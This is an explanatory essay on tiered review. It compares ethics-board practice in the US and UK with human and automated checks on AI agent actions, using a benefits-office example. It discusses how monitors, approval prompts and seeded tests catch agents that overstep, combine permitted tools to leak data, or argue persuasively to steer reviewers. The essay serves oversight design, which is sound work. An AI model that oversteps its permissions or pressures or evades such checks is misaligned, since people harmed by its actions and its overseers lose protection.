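# Matching scrutiny to stakes: tiered review of consequential AI decisions

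## What tiered review is and how ethics boards use it

Tiered review gives risky cases a close look before they take effect and lets routine ones pass with little or no review. For example, an AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or making payments) in a benefits office might open thousands of case files in a day and cancel some people's benefits. Opening a file it did not need usually does almost no harm. If it cancels the wrong person's benefit, that person may miss the rent and be evicted, and restoring the payment a month later would not reverse the eviction.

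Opening a file and cancelling a benefit need different levels of scrutiny. Suppose the agent opens 10,000 files and cancels 20 benefits a day, and staff spend two minutes checking each action. The checking takes 334 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 42 people, and each cancellation still gets only two minutes. If the office instead leaves file openings unchecked and spends half an hour on each cancellation, the checking takes ten hours a day.

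A *tier* is a level of scrutiny. A case's tier should depend on its *stakes*, meaning how bad, likely, widespread and hard to undo the harm from a wrong decision would be. A *consequential decision*, such as cancelling a benefit, is one that can seriously affect a person's rights, money, health or safety, or cause damage that is hard to undo. Several laws set their own thresholds for which decisions count. *Prior review* is scrutiny that a decision must pass before it takes effect.

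Ethics boards, the committees that review research on people before it begins, have sorted cases like this for decades. Americans call them institutional review boards (IRBs), and the British call them research ethics committees (RECs).

### The three US tiers

The US tiers come from the Common Rule, the federal policy on human-subjects research that a federal agency conducts or supports. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) gives the wording in force since January 2019.

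| Tier | Studies that qualify | Reviewer | Duties once the study is under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Those in one of eight listed categories | No committee, though some categories need a limited privacy review | No yearly review |
| Expedited | Minimal-risk studies on a federal list | The chair, or one or more experienced members | Approval for changes; no yearly review unless the board wants one |
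| Full board | The rest | A meeting with a majority of members present | Approval for changes; in most cases a review at least once a year |

A study poses *minimal risk*, the standard for the expedited tier, if the harm or discomfort it is likely to cause is no greater than what people experience in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations.

The exempt categories describe kinds of study, usually with conditions. A survey qualifies if the researcher records the answers so that nobody can readily identify the respondents, or if a leak of the answers would not expose them to prosecution or damage their finances, job prospects, schooling or reputation. A survey that meets neither condition can still be exempt if the board first checks its privacy arrangements, a procedure called limited review. Other categories cover taste tests of wholesome food and brief, harmless experiments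 on consenting adults. HHS gives the example of solving puzzles under different levels of noise for the experiments category.

The rule's section on exemptions does not specify who decides whether a study fits a category, so institutions make their own arrangements. UC San Diego's *Level of Review*, a guide for researchers, requires them to register an exempt study with a university office, which checks it. Researchers may then change the study without telling the board, provided the changes would not affect the exemption. Even exempt studies can accumulate paperwork. The University of Georgia's *Streamlined IRB process updates* (2026) lists forms that the university no longer requires for these studies, such as notices of changes in the study team, and expects this to save researchers and office staff a combined 700 hours over a year.

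A study qualifies for expedited review if it carries no more than minimal risk and uses only procedures on the federal list. *A Framework for Navigating Institutional Review Board (IRB) Oversight* gives finger-prick blood samples, nail clippings and voice recordings as examples of these procedures. A minimal-risk study that is not on the list goes to the full board. This moves some fairly harmless studies up a tier, but it gives people a rule they can apply without much argument. As UC San Diego points out to its researchers, the name is misleading. "Expedited" means that one person can review the study in place of a committee, not that the review will be fast.

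An expedited reviewer can approve a study or require changes, but only a convened board can reject it, so a reviewer who is unwilling to approve a study refers it to the board. This protects researchers from a single hostile reviewer much more than it protects participants from a careless one, because one member can approve a study alone and the rule requires only that the board keep its other members informed of such approvals.

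The full board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. A non-scientist must attend the meeting, and a majority of those present must approve the study. Members with a conflict of interest in a study take no part in its review except to supply information.

### What the 2018 revision changed

The revision generally moved review work to lower tiers. Walch-Patterson (2020), in *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review*, traces it to a 2011 proposal in which HHS noted that reviewers found the old regulations "vague and difficult" to apply. Partly for that reason, full boards sometimes reviewed minimal-risk studies.

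The new text removed oral history, journalism and public health surveillance, among other activities, from the definition of research. It widened the exemptions and created limited review. It also ended compulsory yearly review for studies that qualify for the expedited tier and for any study that has reached data analysis. *Getting Interdisciplinary Teams into the Field*, a paper on disaster research, lists two other changes unrelated to the tiers: extra elements in consent forms, and a single board for some studies run jointly by several institutions.

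Institutions were not ready, and the government put off the compliance date. *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2018), the Federal Register notice of the last delay, allowed institutions to adopt three burden-reducing provisions in the meantime, including the new definition of research and the end of yearly review for certain studies.

Two failed HHS proposals are also instructive for anyone designing tiers. The first would have placed some low-risk studies outside the rules altogether, with no review. Commenters asked who would decide that a study belonged there and how the decision would be documented. The second was a standard tool for deciding whether a study was exempt, which researchers would not support without a chance to validate it. Both objections apply to AI. A person or system still has to decide which cases go into a tier without review, and the sorting method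 needs to be tested before anyone relies on it.

The revision did not remove the vagueness either. In Walch-Patterson's reading, a reviewer given a survey that records names could reasonably exempt it after a privacy check, put it through expedited review, or send it back for more detail.

### The two UK routes

The UK has two routes for health and social care research, which the *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026) sets out in a version that took effect on 28 April 2026. A study goes either to a full committee meeting or to *proportionate review*, in which a sub-committee considers studies that raise no material ethical issues. There is no exempt tier as such. The policy gets a similar result by leaving some activities out of its scope, including clinical audit and most research on anonymous data. (It also uses the word "expedited", but for urgent cases such as a public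 health emergency.)

A full meeting requires five members, including the chair and a lay member. Each committee holds ten full meetings a year. Members are unpaid volunteers and, under the policy, are also expected to serve on sub-committees.

Applicants first estimate which review route their study will take. The Health Research Authority, which runs the committees in England, gives them a toolkit of fixed questions that takes about five minutes. A single "yes" is often enough to send a study to a full meeting, for example if it involves prisoners, adults who cannot consent, X-rays beyond those of routine care, or any delay to a patient's treatment. Drug trials always go to a full meeting, as do questionnaires on highly sensitive topics (the toolkit's examples include sexual activity and mental health). For several types of study, the toolkit also includes an open question about material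 ethical issues not covered by the fixed questions.

Staff check after submission that the study suits the lighter route, and the sub-committee may still refer it to the full committee, according to IRAS's *Ethical review (REC)*, the help page of the online application system. These checks keep the process from being *self-classification*, in which the party whose case is up for review chooses its tier. But the committees do not investigate whether what applicants write is true. Staff therefore have little chance of catching an applicant who leaves out an awkward fact, though they can catch one who has misread the questions.

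The lighter route handled 33% of studies in 2018, 21% in 2021 and 2022, and 30% in 2025, according to the Health Research Authority's *Proportionate Review*. The authority attributes the fall partly to its own efforts to get studies onto the right route and partly to changes in student research, so we can't tell from these figures how many studies had been on the wrong one. The lighter route is not dramatically faster. Its median was 20 days in 2025, while a full meeting has at most 30 days to reach a first outcome, according to the Health Research Authority's *The approvals process for non-CTIMPs*, which covers studies other than drug trials. The main saving is probably in committee members' time.

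### The same structure in AI

An organisation can review an AI system, or a particular use of it, before deployment, much as an ethics board reviews a whole study. It can also review single actions while an agent works, which is closer to sitting in on each of a researcher's interviews, something boards rarely do.

The European Union's AI Act applies tiers to whole systems. It requires human oversight, including the power to override or stop a system, only for systems it classes as high-risk, as Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) note in the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. In the benefits office, review at this level would determine whether the agent may cancel benefits at all.

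The AI company Anthropic has published a scheme for reviewing single actions by its programming agent, Claude Code. The agent originally asked the user to allow or refuse each command or file change, a request called an *approval prompt*. People who face many such prompts stop reading them closely, which is known as *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the replacement. The agent may read and search files freely, since neither can alter anything. It may also edit files inside the project folder, where version control records each change. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to an *automated check*, a model or rule that decides without a person whether to allow, block or escalate an action.

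The resemblance to exempt and expedited review is fairly close, except that an expedited reviewer cannot refuse a study, while the automated check routinely refuses actions and leaves the agent to find a safer way. A person takes over after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. Other schemes add a tier that boards lack. For example, OpenAI's Operator agent declines some tasks outright.

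Decisions at the system level also determine how individual actions are handled, so a wrong decision affects every action that follows. For example, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) mentions that Garner Health used one central setting to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

### Two kinds of error and three recurring faults

*Under-tiering* means assigning a case to a lighter tier than its stakes warrant, as when the benefits agent's cancellations are put in the same tier as its file reads. *Over-tiering* is the opposite, as when staff must approve every file the agent opens. Over-tiering is less safe than it looks because it uses up attention that the serious cases need.

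Ethics boards' experience shows three faults that keep coming back:

- Like cases land in different tiers, depending on who does the sorting.
- Applicants steer their cases towards lighter review.
- Reviewers have more cases than they can examine with care.

### How far the boards' record carries over

The conditions behind these faults also exist in AI. Applicants prefer light review because it lets researchers start recruiting sooner and spares programmers from permission prompts. Anthropic reports that many users had given Claude Code blanket permission to run commands for convenience. Claude Code's auto mode suspends such permissions because otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would skip auto mode's check.

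Reviewers are scarce in both settings, whether they are volunteers who meet ten times a year or developers busy with other work. The standards are also loose. "Minimal risk" and "material ethical issues" are open to interpretation, and so is "high-stakes decisions", which should have human approval under Singapore's governance framework for agents, according to Bengio and colleagues. A designer should therefore expect all three faults in an AI scheme until there is evidence against them.

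The most obvious difference between ethics boards and AI approval prompts is volume. If 1,191 proportionate reviews made up 30% of the UK caseload in 2025, the committees reviewed roughly 4,000 studies that year. According to Anthropic, approval prompts ask a developer for dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. At forty each, a hundred developers make about as many decisions in one day as the UK's committees make in a year. Users approve 97% of the prompts, which doesn't prove carelessness, since most of those are surely harmless. But the volume makes overload look like a worse problem for AI than for ethics boards, and the usual remedy of recruiting more members looks hopeless because no one can recruit enough.

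A UK committee can consult an outside expert and put questions to the applicant, who has up to 60 days to answer, but an AI agent's next command needs a verdict in seconds. What boards achieve through discussion is therefore weak evidence about the review of single actions, though it is still good evidence about review before deployment, where a delay of a few weeks is often tolerable.

The applicant may also be an AI agent, which can produce a persuasive argument for what it wants to do, and another one moments after a refusal. Steering could therefore become easier than it ever was for researchers. However, the reviewer does not have to read the argument. Anthropic's check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's commentary. When Anthropic included that commentary and the output of earlier commands, the check did worse on a set of real cases in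 which the agent had overstepped. An ethics board has to rely on the researcher's description because the study has not begun. The boards' record on steering may therefore be too pessimistic a guide to reviews of single actions, but probably not to deployment reviews, where the applicant is again an organisation describing its own project.

Automation should also reduce disagreement among committees that each interpret a phrase like "minimal risk", because one model with one set of instructions will classify similar cases more consistently. But any mistake it makes will recur whenever the same kind of case comes up.

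Finally, AI reviewers can face many copies of a case without warning. A *seeded case* is a known bad case placed in the review queue to measure the *detection rate*, the share of harmful cases that a review catches. Anthropic used this method on 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 143 times, a detection rate of 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

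The person and the check judged the same commands. Both caught 137, the check alone caught 800, the person alone caught 6, and both missed 110. Adding the person to the check would have raised the detection rate by about half a percentage point.

Testing an ethics board this way would mean writing a plausible bad study and taking up a committee's time with it, for one data point. The same test takes little effort with AI, so a designer can measure and correct faults that a board might never notice. This weakens every pessimistic conclusion drawn from the boards' record. A *random audit*, which closely reviews a random sample of cases from a lighter tier to find any that belonged in a stricter one, also takes little effort with AI.

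The 13.6% figure may not hold outside the study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so people protecting their own systems might do better. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, and subtler ones would presumably be harder to catch.

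## Deciding which AI decisions to review in advance

Prior review is one way to control a risky decision. An organisation can also let the decision take effect and audit it later, rely on liability (which makes whoever caused the harm pay for it), or prohibit decisions of that kind. The choice depends mainly on whether anyone can undo the harm, how fast it spreads and who suffers it.

### Prior review and its alternatives

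Suppose reviewers would catch the same share of wrong decisions whether they looked before or after the decisions took effect. The advantage of looking first is that it prevents the part of the harm that no later correction can repair. Per decision, that advantage is worth

*p* × *d* × *h*

where *p* is the chance that the decision is wrong, *d* is the detection rate and *h* is the irreparable part of the harm. The price is delay, which affects every decision, including the right ones.

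Suppose that 5% of the benefits office's cancellations are wrong, that reviewers catch 80% of those, and that each wrong one does $2,000 of irreparable harm. Prior review then prevents an average of $80 of harm per cancellation, so it is worthwhile if the wait costs the office $30 a case. If 1% of file openings are wrong and each wrong one does ten cents of lasting harm, prior review prevents less than a tenth of a cent of harm per opening, and a wait of a few seconds probably costs more than that.

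Whether prior review is worth the delay depends as much on the detection rate as on the stakes. At the 13.6% rate that Anthropic measured for approval prompts, the advantage of reviewing cancellations in advance drops to $13.60, and the office would do better to let them through and audit them afterwards.

Audits are less of a burden than advance review because they delay nothing and can work from a sample. But if the office audits once a week, the agent can make the same mistake in 100 cancellations before anyone looks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of how organisations control what agents may do, makes the related point that a log written after an irreversible action cannot prevent it.

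Liability requires no reviewers and leaves the choice of precautions to the party that knows the system best. It works well when a loss is large and easy to trace and the party at fault can pay, but badly when small losses are spread over many people, since hardly anyone sues over $45. It matters most when a decision harms someone other than the decision-maker. A developer whose agent deletes her own files already has good reason to be careful, but when a benefits office's decision leads to a claimant's eviction, the claimant bears the loss.

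Prohibition suits decisions that almost no reviewer would approve. The EU added two such bans to its AI Act, effective 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. They cover AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A ban takes no reviewer time, but it also blocks the rare case that deserved to pass, so it is a poor fit where good and bad cases look alike.

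### The case against prior review

Critics of ethics boards think they stop too much research. In *The Censor's Hand* (2015), the law professor Carl Schneider argues that research seldom hurts people badly and that boards cannot reliably pick out the studies that will. He also argues that boards delay or discourage research that would have saved lives, and that nobody counts the lives lost. He thinks that courts, employers and professional discipline restrain researchers with fewer drawbacks. The historian Zachary Schrag makes a narrower complaint in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010), that regulators wrote the rules with medical experiments in mind, then extended them to interviews and surveys without good evidence that these were hurting anyone.

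Defenders of the boards reply that some harms cannot be compensated, and that the people who suffer them often have difficulty judging the risk or suing. Their standard example is the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors observed syphilis in several hundred Black men for forty years without treating it. Defenders add that injuries may be rare because of review, in which case the low count is no argument for abolishing the boards.

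One low-risk study shows both the delay that advance review can involve and the protection it can add. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed a project in which nurses at 14 hospitals noted everyday failures on pocket cards. On average, the hospitals took 45 working days to apply to their boards, and the boards took another 14 to approve. No hospital had to change the protocol or consent form. Those two or three months seem to have achieved very little, although competing demands at two hospitals account for some of the wait. However, the project team also worked with the boards to keep supervisors out of the room while nurses decided whether to take part, which protected staff who might have felt they could not refuse.

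The critics' point that harm is rare applies more strongly to single AI actions, most of which are harmless, than to research. Schrag's complaint also applies, since a programmer who must approve every file read because some shell commands are dangerous is following rules written for a different kind of case.

Schneider's preferred remedies work less well for AI agents. A researcher knows she can lose her job and reputation if she injures a participant. An AI agent has neither, so any penalty has to fall on the company that built it or the office that deployed it. That company or office may then correct every copy of the agent at once, which is more than a disciplinary hearing achieves, but only after the first victims have been hurt.

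Defenders of prior review of an agent's actions argue that it prevents harm nobody sees. Seeded cases can test this, so defenders should be able to produce a detection rate. The critics are right about most single actions, but not about the few that cause lasting harm to people who had no say in them.

### The Michigan catheter study

Somebody has to decide which activities need review at all. Ethics boards cover research but not *quality improvement*, the routine work of making care better, and a project in Michigan was hard to classify as one or the other. O'Reilly (2008) reported that more than 100 intensive-care units there cut their average rate of catheter-related bloodstream infections by 66% using a checklist of proven steps, such as washing hands and removing catheters that patients no longer needed. Johns Hopkins University ran the project with the state's hospital association and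 federal money.

The Hopkins ethics board granted the project an exemption for research on existing records, although Peter Pronovost, the lead researcher, had asked for a different exemption. The one it granted did not fit, because the records did not yet exist when the board received the application in September 2003. The hospitals collected their data between March 2004 and September 2005.

The results appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in December 2006. According to Relias Media's *Here's how the Johns Hopkins and OHRP controversy unfolded*, a single complaint then led the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the federal regulator, to open an inquiry. Hopkins argued in its defense that its own part was exempt research and that the hospitals' part was quality improvement.

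In July 2007 OHRP (2007) rejected both. The application had said the project would involve human subjects in Michigan, and the published article tested hypotheses and called the checklist a "study intervention". OHRP also noted that an activity can be both quality improvement and research. Since the project was not exempt, the team should also have dealt with informed consent for both patients and the staff who treated them.

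According to OHRP's letter of November 2007, Hopkins had already told Pronovost to suspend the project's activities and had begun checking its other quality-improvement proposals. O'Reilly describes the suspension as the regulator's order and reports that physicians feared it would stifle other safety work.

The dispute ended in February 2008, largely in the hospitals' favour. In its letter to the hospital association (2008), OHRP accepted that the checklist had become standard practice in Michigan and that hospitals were using it only to care for patients. They therefore needed no board approval to resume collecting data or to pass it to Hopkins without patients' identities. OHRP added in its letter to Hopkins (2008) that the original project would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent. Patel and colleagues later wrote that the regulator had wanted full board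 approval with patient consent, which is stricter than anything in either letter.

So the argument had been over whether the project needed no review or review by one experienced member. Hopkins had placed it one tier too low. The critics can fairly point to the months of data lost from a life-saving programme. But a single reviewer could have settled the matter in 2003 with little effort, and most of the damage came from discovering the error four years late.

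A few months later Pronovost asked about taking the programme to other states. The regulator, OHRP, answered in *Indwelling Catheter QI Procedures* (2008) that it would not be research there, because the hospitals were adopting it to improve care. The programme counts as research if someone starts it for a research purpose, or alters or controls it to answer a research question. Otherwise, only the data collection used to study it can fall under the rules.

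The same checklist, with the same risk to the patient, was covered by the rules in Michigan in 2004 but not elsewhere in 2008. The UK draws a similar line. IRAS's *Collated Question-specific guidance for Project Filter* defines research as an attempt to derive generalisable or transferable knowledge, and a project that is solely audit or service evaluation needs no application. A project's purpose is a poor guide to its stakes, though it matters somewhat, since a researcher may want to keep to a protocol when a patient would be better off without it. An office that reviewed AI "experiments" but not "process improvements" would give its staff a reason to call their projects process improvements. It should instead decide what to review based on what the agent can do to people.

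### System, use, plan or action

The regulator's 2008 answer separated a programme from the study of it and judged each by itself. An AI reviewer faces a similar choice of unit. In the benefits office there are four candidates:

| Unit | Example | What a reviewer of this unit can miss |
|---|---|---|
| System | The agent as a whole | What the office will use it for |
| Use | Cancelling benefits when a renewal form is overdue | Unusual claimants |
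| Plan | Checking 300 overdue claims this week and cancelling those with no reply | Changes once the work has begun |
| Single action | Cancelling one named person's benefit | How the action combines with others |

Approving an AI's work in larger units requires fewer reviews and allows more thought about each, but larger units are vaguer because the reviewer is judging actions that have not happened yet. A plan is a useful middle level. It is short enough to read and shows what the separate actions are meant to achieve, and people seem more willing to reject a plan than a single command.

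Surapani and colleagues favour checking the smallest unit, the *tool call*, which is a single request an agent makes to outside software. Every call should be checked as the agent makes it, and the check should sit outside the model, because a model may not follow its instructions to behave well. This is the right place to stop a bad action, since it is the last point before the action happens and the exact recipient, file or amount is visible, but that doesn't mean a person should do the checking.

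Ethics boards have tried splitting projects too. *Human subjects protection issues in QUERI implementation research* (Chaney, Rabuck and colleagues, 2008) describes a programme to improve depression care for US veterans that kept changing as clinics tried it out. Because of these changes, some boards could not judge the programme and asked for it in parts. At one site, the board exempted an expert panel and a set of staff interviews, reviewed a survey of clinicians, and decided that a software tool built by the participants was not research.

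Reviewing the pieces separately gave each one the scrutiny that suited it, which a single verdict on the whole project could not have done. But the researchers and the board had to track every piece as a separate application, with its own changes and renewals, and both found this a burden. Software can do that tracking for an AI agent with almost no human effort. The researchers also sent an overview of the whole project with the first piece, so that reviewers could judge each part in context. Similarly, whoever judges a single action by an AI agent should see the plan it belongs to.

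### Small decisions that add up

Reviewing actions one at a time can miss serious harm that adds up across many small actions, even when nobody intends to evade review. Suppose the benefits office requires a person to approve any deduction above $50, and the agent recovers old overpayments in deductions of $45, so none of them reaches a reviewer. If the agent takes six from the same claimant in a month, she loses $270, which may be her food budget. If it has misread a rule and takes one from each of 2,000 claimants, the office has wrongly collected $90,000.

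Small risks accumulate over many actions. If an AI takes a thousand actions that each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, even though each action looks safe enough to let through on its own.

Some combinations of actions are harmful even though they never add up to a large total. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends an email, when it is permitted to do each. An assistant with access to a person's calendar, location, email and contacts may work out relationships that it could not infer from any one of them.

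Running totals deal with the first problem. With a limit of $100 per claimant per month, a person reviews the third $45 deduction. With a limit of $5,000 a day for any one rule, reviewers discover the misread rule at the 112th claimant, before the other 1,888 lose anything. The designer has to decide in advance what to add up (money, people affected, records deleted), and harms that nobody thought to count will still escape this check.

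Combinations are harder, because the check has to account for what the agent has already read and where that information might go. Surapani and colleagues list limits on accumulation among the main unsolved problems in controlling agents. Researchers have proposed ideas such as labels that follow data from one tool to the next, but there is no settled method. Until there is one, a cautious designer can separate capabilities that are dangerous together, for example by not letting the agent that reads medical files send external email.

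### Why one consent screen is not enough

In many systems, the user gives permission once, before the agent starts work. Surapani and colleagues consider this weaker than the familiar screen where a user gives one app access to another account, because the agent's user approves a set of tools before anyone knows which calls the agent will make.

An approval can also become outdated. Suppose a supervisor tells the agent on Monday to cancel claims with overdue renewal forms, and on Wednesday the office extends the deadline by a month. On Thursday the agent is still cancelling claims. Its credentials are valid and the supervisor did approve the work, but the reason for the approval no longer exists. As Surapani and colleagues put it, a call that was proper as the first step of a task may be improper as the fiftieth, particularly if the agent has passed parts of the work to other agents. An expiry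 date on the agent's credentials helps only a little, since the task can end or change before they expire.

It is better to tie each approval to one task, with a maximum number of uses, and end it when the task finishes or the instructions change. The system then asks again only before an action with serious consequences. Asking again at every step brings back approval fatigue and tempts users to tick a box that permanently remembers their answer. In the example, the new deadline would have cancelled Monday's approval, and the supervisor would have had to answer one extra question that week.

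### What the laws cover

Legislators have had to make the same choices of scope and unit, and they have made them differently. This is how four sets of rules stand in December 2026:

| Rules | What is in scope | How much the AI must contribute | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Listed uses, including employment, education, credit assessment and essential services; also AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Use in a listed area is usually enough | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for products |
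| US federal policy on high-impact AI | Federal agencies' decisions and actions with legal, material, binding or significant effects | Its output is a principal basis for the decision | April 2026 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, essential government services and benefits | Its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | 1 January 2027 |
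| California's privacy regulations | Financial services, housing, education, employment, health care | It makes the decision without real human involvement | 1 January 2027 |

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, the National Law Review reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the later date for products. The European Commission had wanted the duties to start once technical standards were complete, but Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that the final text sets fixed dates that apply whether or not the standards are ready. The Act's requirement of human oversight for high-risk systems is therefore not yet binding.

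The US federal category comes from a White House budget office memo. According to FAS, a science policy group, it replaced the Biden administration's "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI categories. The "principal basis" wording appears in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* gives April 2026 as the deadline for healthcare agencies to adopt minimum risk-management practices, with exemptions for some pilots and waivers in some other cases.

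Colorado has moved away from advance review. Its 2024 AI law, which never took effect, would have required risk management and impact assessments. The legislature replaced it in 2026 with a law based on disclosure and consumer rights, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a company must disclose that it uses an automated decision-making system before the system influences a decision. A person who then gets an adverse outcome can ask for a human to reconsider it, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The state attorney general enforces the law. The bill as introduced gave individuals no new right to sue, but it specified how developers and users of a system share fault in discrimination cases under existing law.

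Some of the boundaries in Colorado's law are not yet settled. The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, and an interim draft came out in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to the draft's presumption about when a system "materially influences" a decision, and asked for at least twelve more months to comply.

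California's regulations cover fewer companies and systems. They exempt businesses below certain thresholds of revenue and data use (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). For a significant decision, a covered business must generally let people opt out of the automated system or appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

Suppose a large private lender uses a model to score applicants, and a loan officer reads each score and usually follows it. The EU Act will cover the model because credit assessment is on its list, though some listed systems can qualify for exemptions. Colorado covers it because the score affects the outcome. The federal policy does not, since the lender is not an agency. California's regulations cover it unless the officer understands the score, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to decide otherwise.

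California's test is sensible in principle, but it makes a system's coverage depend on how carefully one person reviews its output. If an officer analyses every score at first but later approves them by habit, the system falls under the rules again, probably without anyone noticing. A company that relies on her involvement should test it with cases seeded with known errors. Colorado's test avoids this problem, but it covers many more systems in which a careful person really does decide.

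Neither state's rules cover an agent that deletes a company's customer database or pays a forged invoice, because both apply to decisions about a person's access to things like jobs, loans and housing. They also don't account for small harms that add up across cases. An organisation that reviewed only the decisions covered by either state's rules would give a rejected loan more attention than a command that could shut the business down. It needs its own list of actions that destroy data, move money or send information outside the organisation, with running totals for the small ones.

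## Setting the lines between tiers

Once an organisation has listed the actions it worries about, it has to decide how closely to check each kind. The benefits office is the example from here on, with the same invented numbers throughout. Its agents take 10,000 actions a day. Of these, 9,000 go ahead automatically and are logged, 900 wait for one reviewer's approval, and 100, including the day's 20 cancellations, wait for approval from a panel of three.

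### Five criteria

The office can judge an action's stakes by severity, probability, reversibility, the number of people affected, and *detectability*, meaning how likely anyone is to notice a mistake afterwards.

Severity depends on the person as well as the action. A $45 deduction is a nuisance to a claimant with savings, but it may be a week's food money for one without. If the office doesn't know whether a claimant has savings, it should assume she has none.

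Probability is the chance that the action is wrong, and it varies widely within one kind of action. Cancelling a benefit is unlikely to be wrong if the claimant has written to say she has found a job, but much more likely to be wrong if she has only failed to answer a letter. The office also knows least about this criterion at the start, because a new agent has no track record.

Reversibility should refer to the harm and not just the action, as the eviction example showed. How long the harm lasts matters too. The National Academies' *Defining, Interpreting, and Applying Concepts of Risk and Benefit in Clinical Research*, a chapter on studies involving children, lists duration alongside probability and severity.

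The number of people affected matters most for actions that look small. An agent's edit to the template for reminder letters may look as minor as correcting one claimant's address, but it affects thousands of claimants at once.

When setting tiers, it is easy to overlook whether anyone would notice a mistake. A claimant whose payment stops will phone, but one whom the agent wrongly tells she doesn't qualify may never find out. Nobody then corrects the mistake, and a harm that could have been reversed becomes permanent. That is a reason for a stricter tier, but such mistakes are often hard for a reviewer to notice beforehand too, usually because the file lacks the fact that would reveal them. A stricter tier then achieves little unless the reviewer has time to phone the claimant and ask.

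### A matrix, a score or a list

The criteria often conflict. An office that sorted decisions by reversibility alone would review the permanent deletion of a duplicate scan more closely than a reversible one-week suspension of someone's benefit, even though the deletion is harmless and the suspension may make that person miserable.

A matrix deals with two criteria at a time. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, classify agents' actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. The benefits office might fill in such a matrix like this:

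| | Little damage if wrong | Much damage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Opening a file: log only | Suspending a benefit for a week: one reviewer |
| Hard to undo | Deleting a duplicate scan: log only | Cancelling a benefit: panel |

The table's main advantage is that anyone can read it and dispute it. But it leaves out three of the five criteria, and its cells are crude. Huang and Zhou warn that coarse sorting blocks safe actions and that very fine sorting becomes a burden to maintain. A matrix with all five criteria and three grades for each would have 243 cells, too many for anyone to fill in thoughtfully.

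A points score can include any number of criteria, but low marks on some can offset a high mark on another. Suppose the office marks each of five criteria from 1 to 5 and adds up the marks. An action that could kill someone but is otherwise unremarkable gets 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9. An action that is slightly worrying in every respect gets 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 10 and ranks above it.

One repair is to let each extra point stand for the same multiple, such as ten times the probability or ten times the loss. Adding points then multiplies the underlying quantities, which is the right way to combine probability, severity and number affected. The other is to set a floor, so that any action with the top mark for severity goes to the panel whatever its total. In the UK toolkit for ethics applications, a single "yes" can likewise send a study to a full meeting.

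The third format is a list of named actions. In what Huang and Zhou call an approval gate, software first blocks every action on a list of dangerous ones, then allows every action on a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The blocking rules come first so that an action on both lists is stopped. This is fast and predictable, but an action's name is a poor guide to its effect. "Send an email" could mean sending an appointment reminder or sending 5,000 medical files to a stranger. The entries therefore need conditions, such as limits on the recipient or the amount of money involved.

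An office can combine these methods. It can use a matrix or a score to assign each common type of action to a tier, list the results, and have its software apply the list.

### General standards and fixed lists

A list doesn't cover actions that nobody foresaw. A reviewer can apply a general standard to any action, as with minimal risk in American research ethics. But reviewers can disagree about what a general standard means, and ethics boards do interpret minimal risk differently.

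The comparison with "daily life" is part of the trouble, because daily life covers an enormous range of risks. The National Academies cite Kopelman's complaint that the definition tries to explain something obscure by something more obscure. Another problem is whose daily life counts. In 1977 a national commission proposed using the daily lives of healthy children. The 1981 regulations left out the word "healthy", and their preamble referred to the daily lives of the research subjects themselves. On that reading, a researcher could expose children from dangerous neighbourhoods to more risk than other children, because those from dangerous neighbourhoods were used to it.

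The National Academies rejected this reading as unjust and tied the threshold to the life of an average, healthy child. They still allowed the estimate of risk to vary from child to child. An injection into the muscle, for example, can fall below the threshold for most children but above it for a child with haemophilia, for whom it is dangerous.

The benefits office could easily repeat the mistake if its standard for light review were "no more disruption than the claimant is used to". Its agents could then take more chances with people whose payments already arrive late. The office should set one limit on acceptable disruption for everyone and assess how much the action would disrupt each claimant. A week's delay might be within the limit for someone with savings but far beyond it for someone whose rent is due on Friday.

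A fixed list avoids most of these arguments, but it misses cases and goes out of date. Suppose the office's list was complete in January, and in March its agents gain a tool for booking home visits. If unlisted actions go ahead by default, nobody reviews the bookings. If they go to a person, reviewers spend their day on harmless bookings until someone updates the list.

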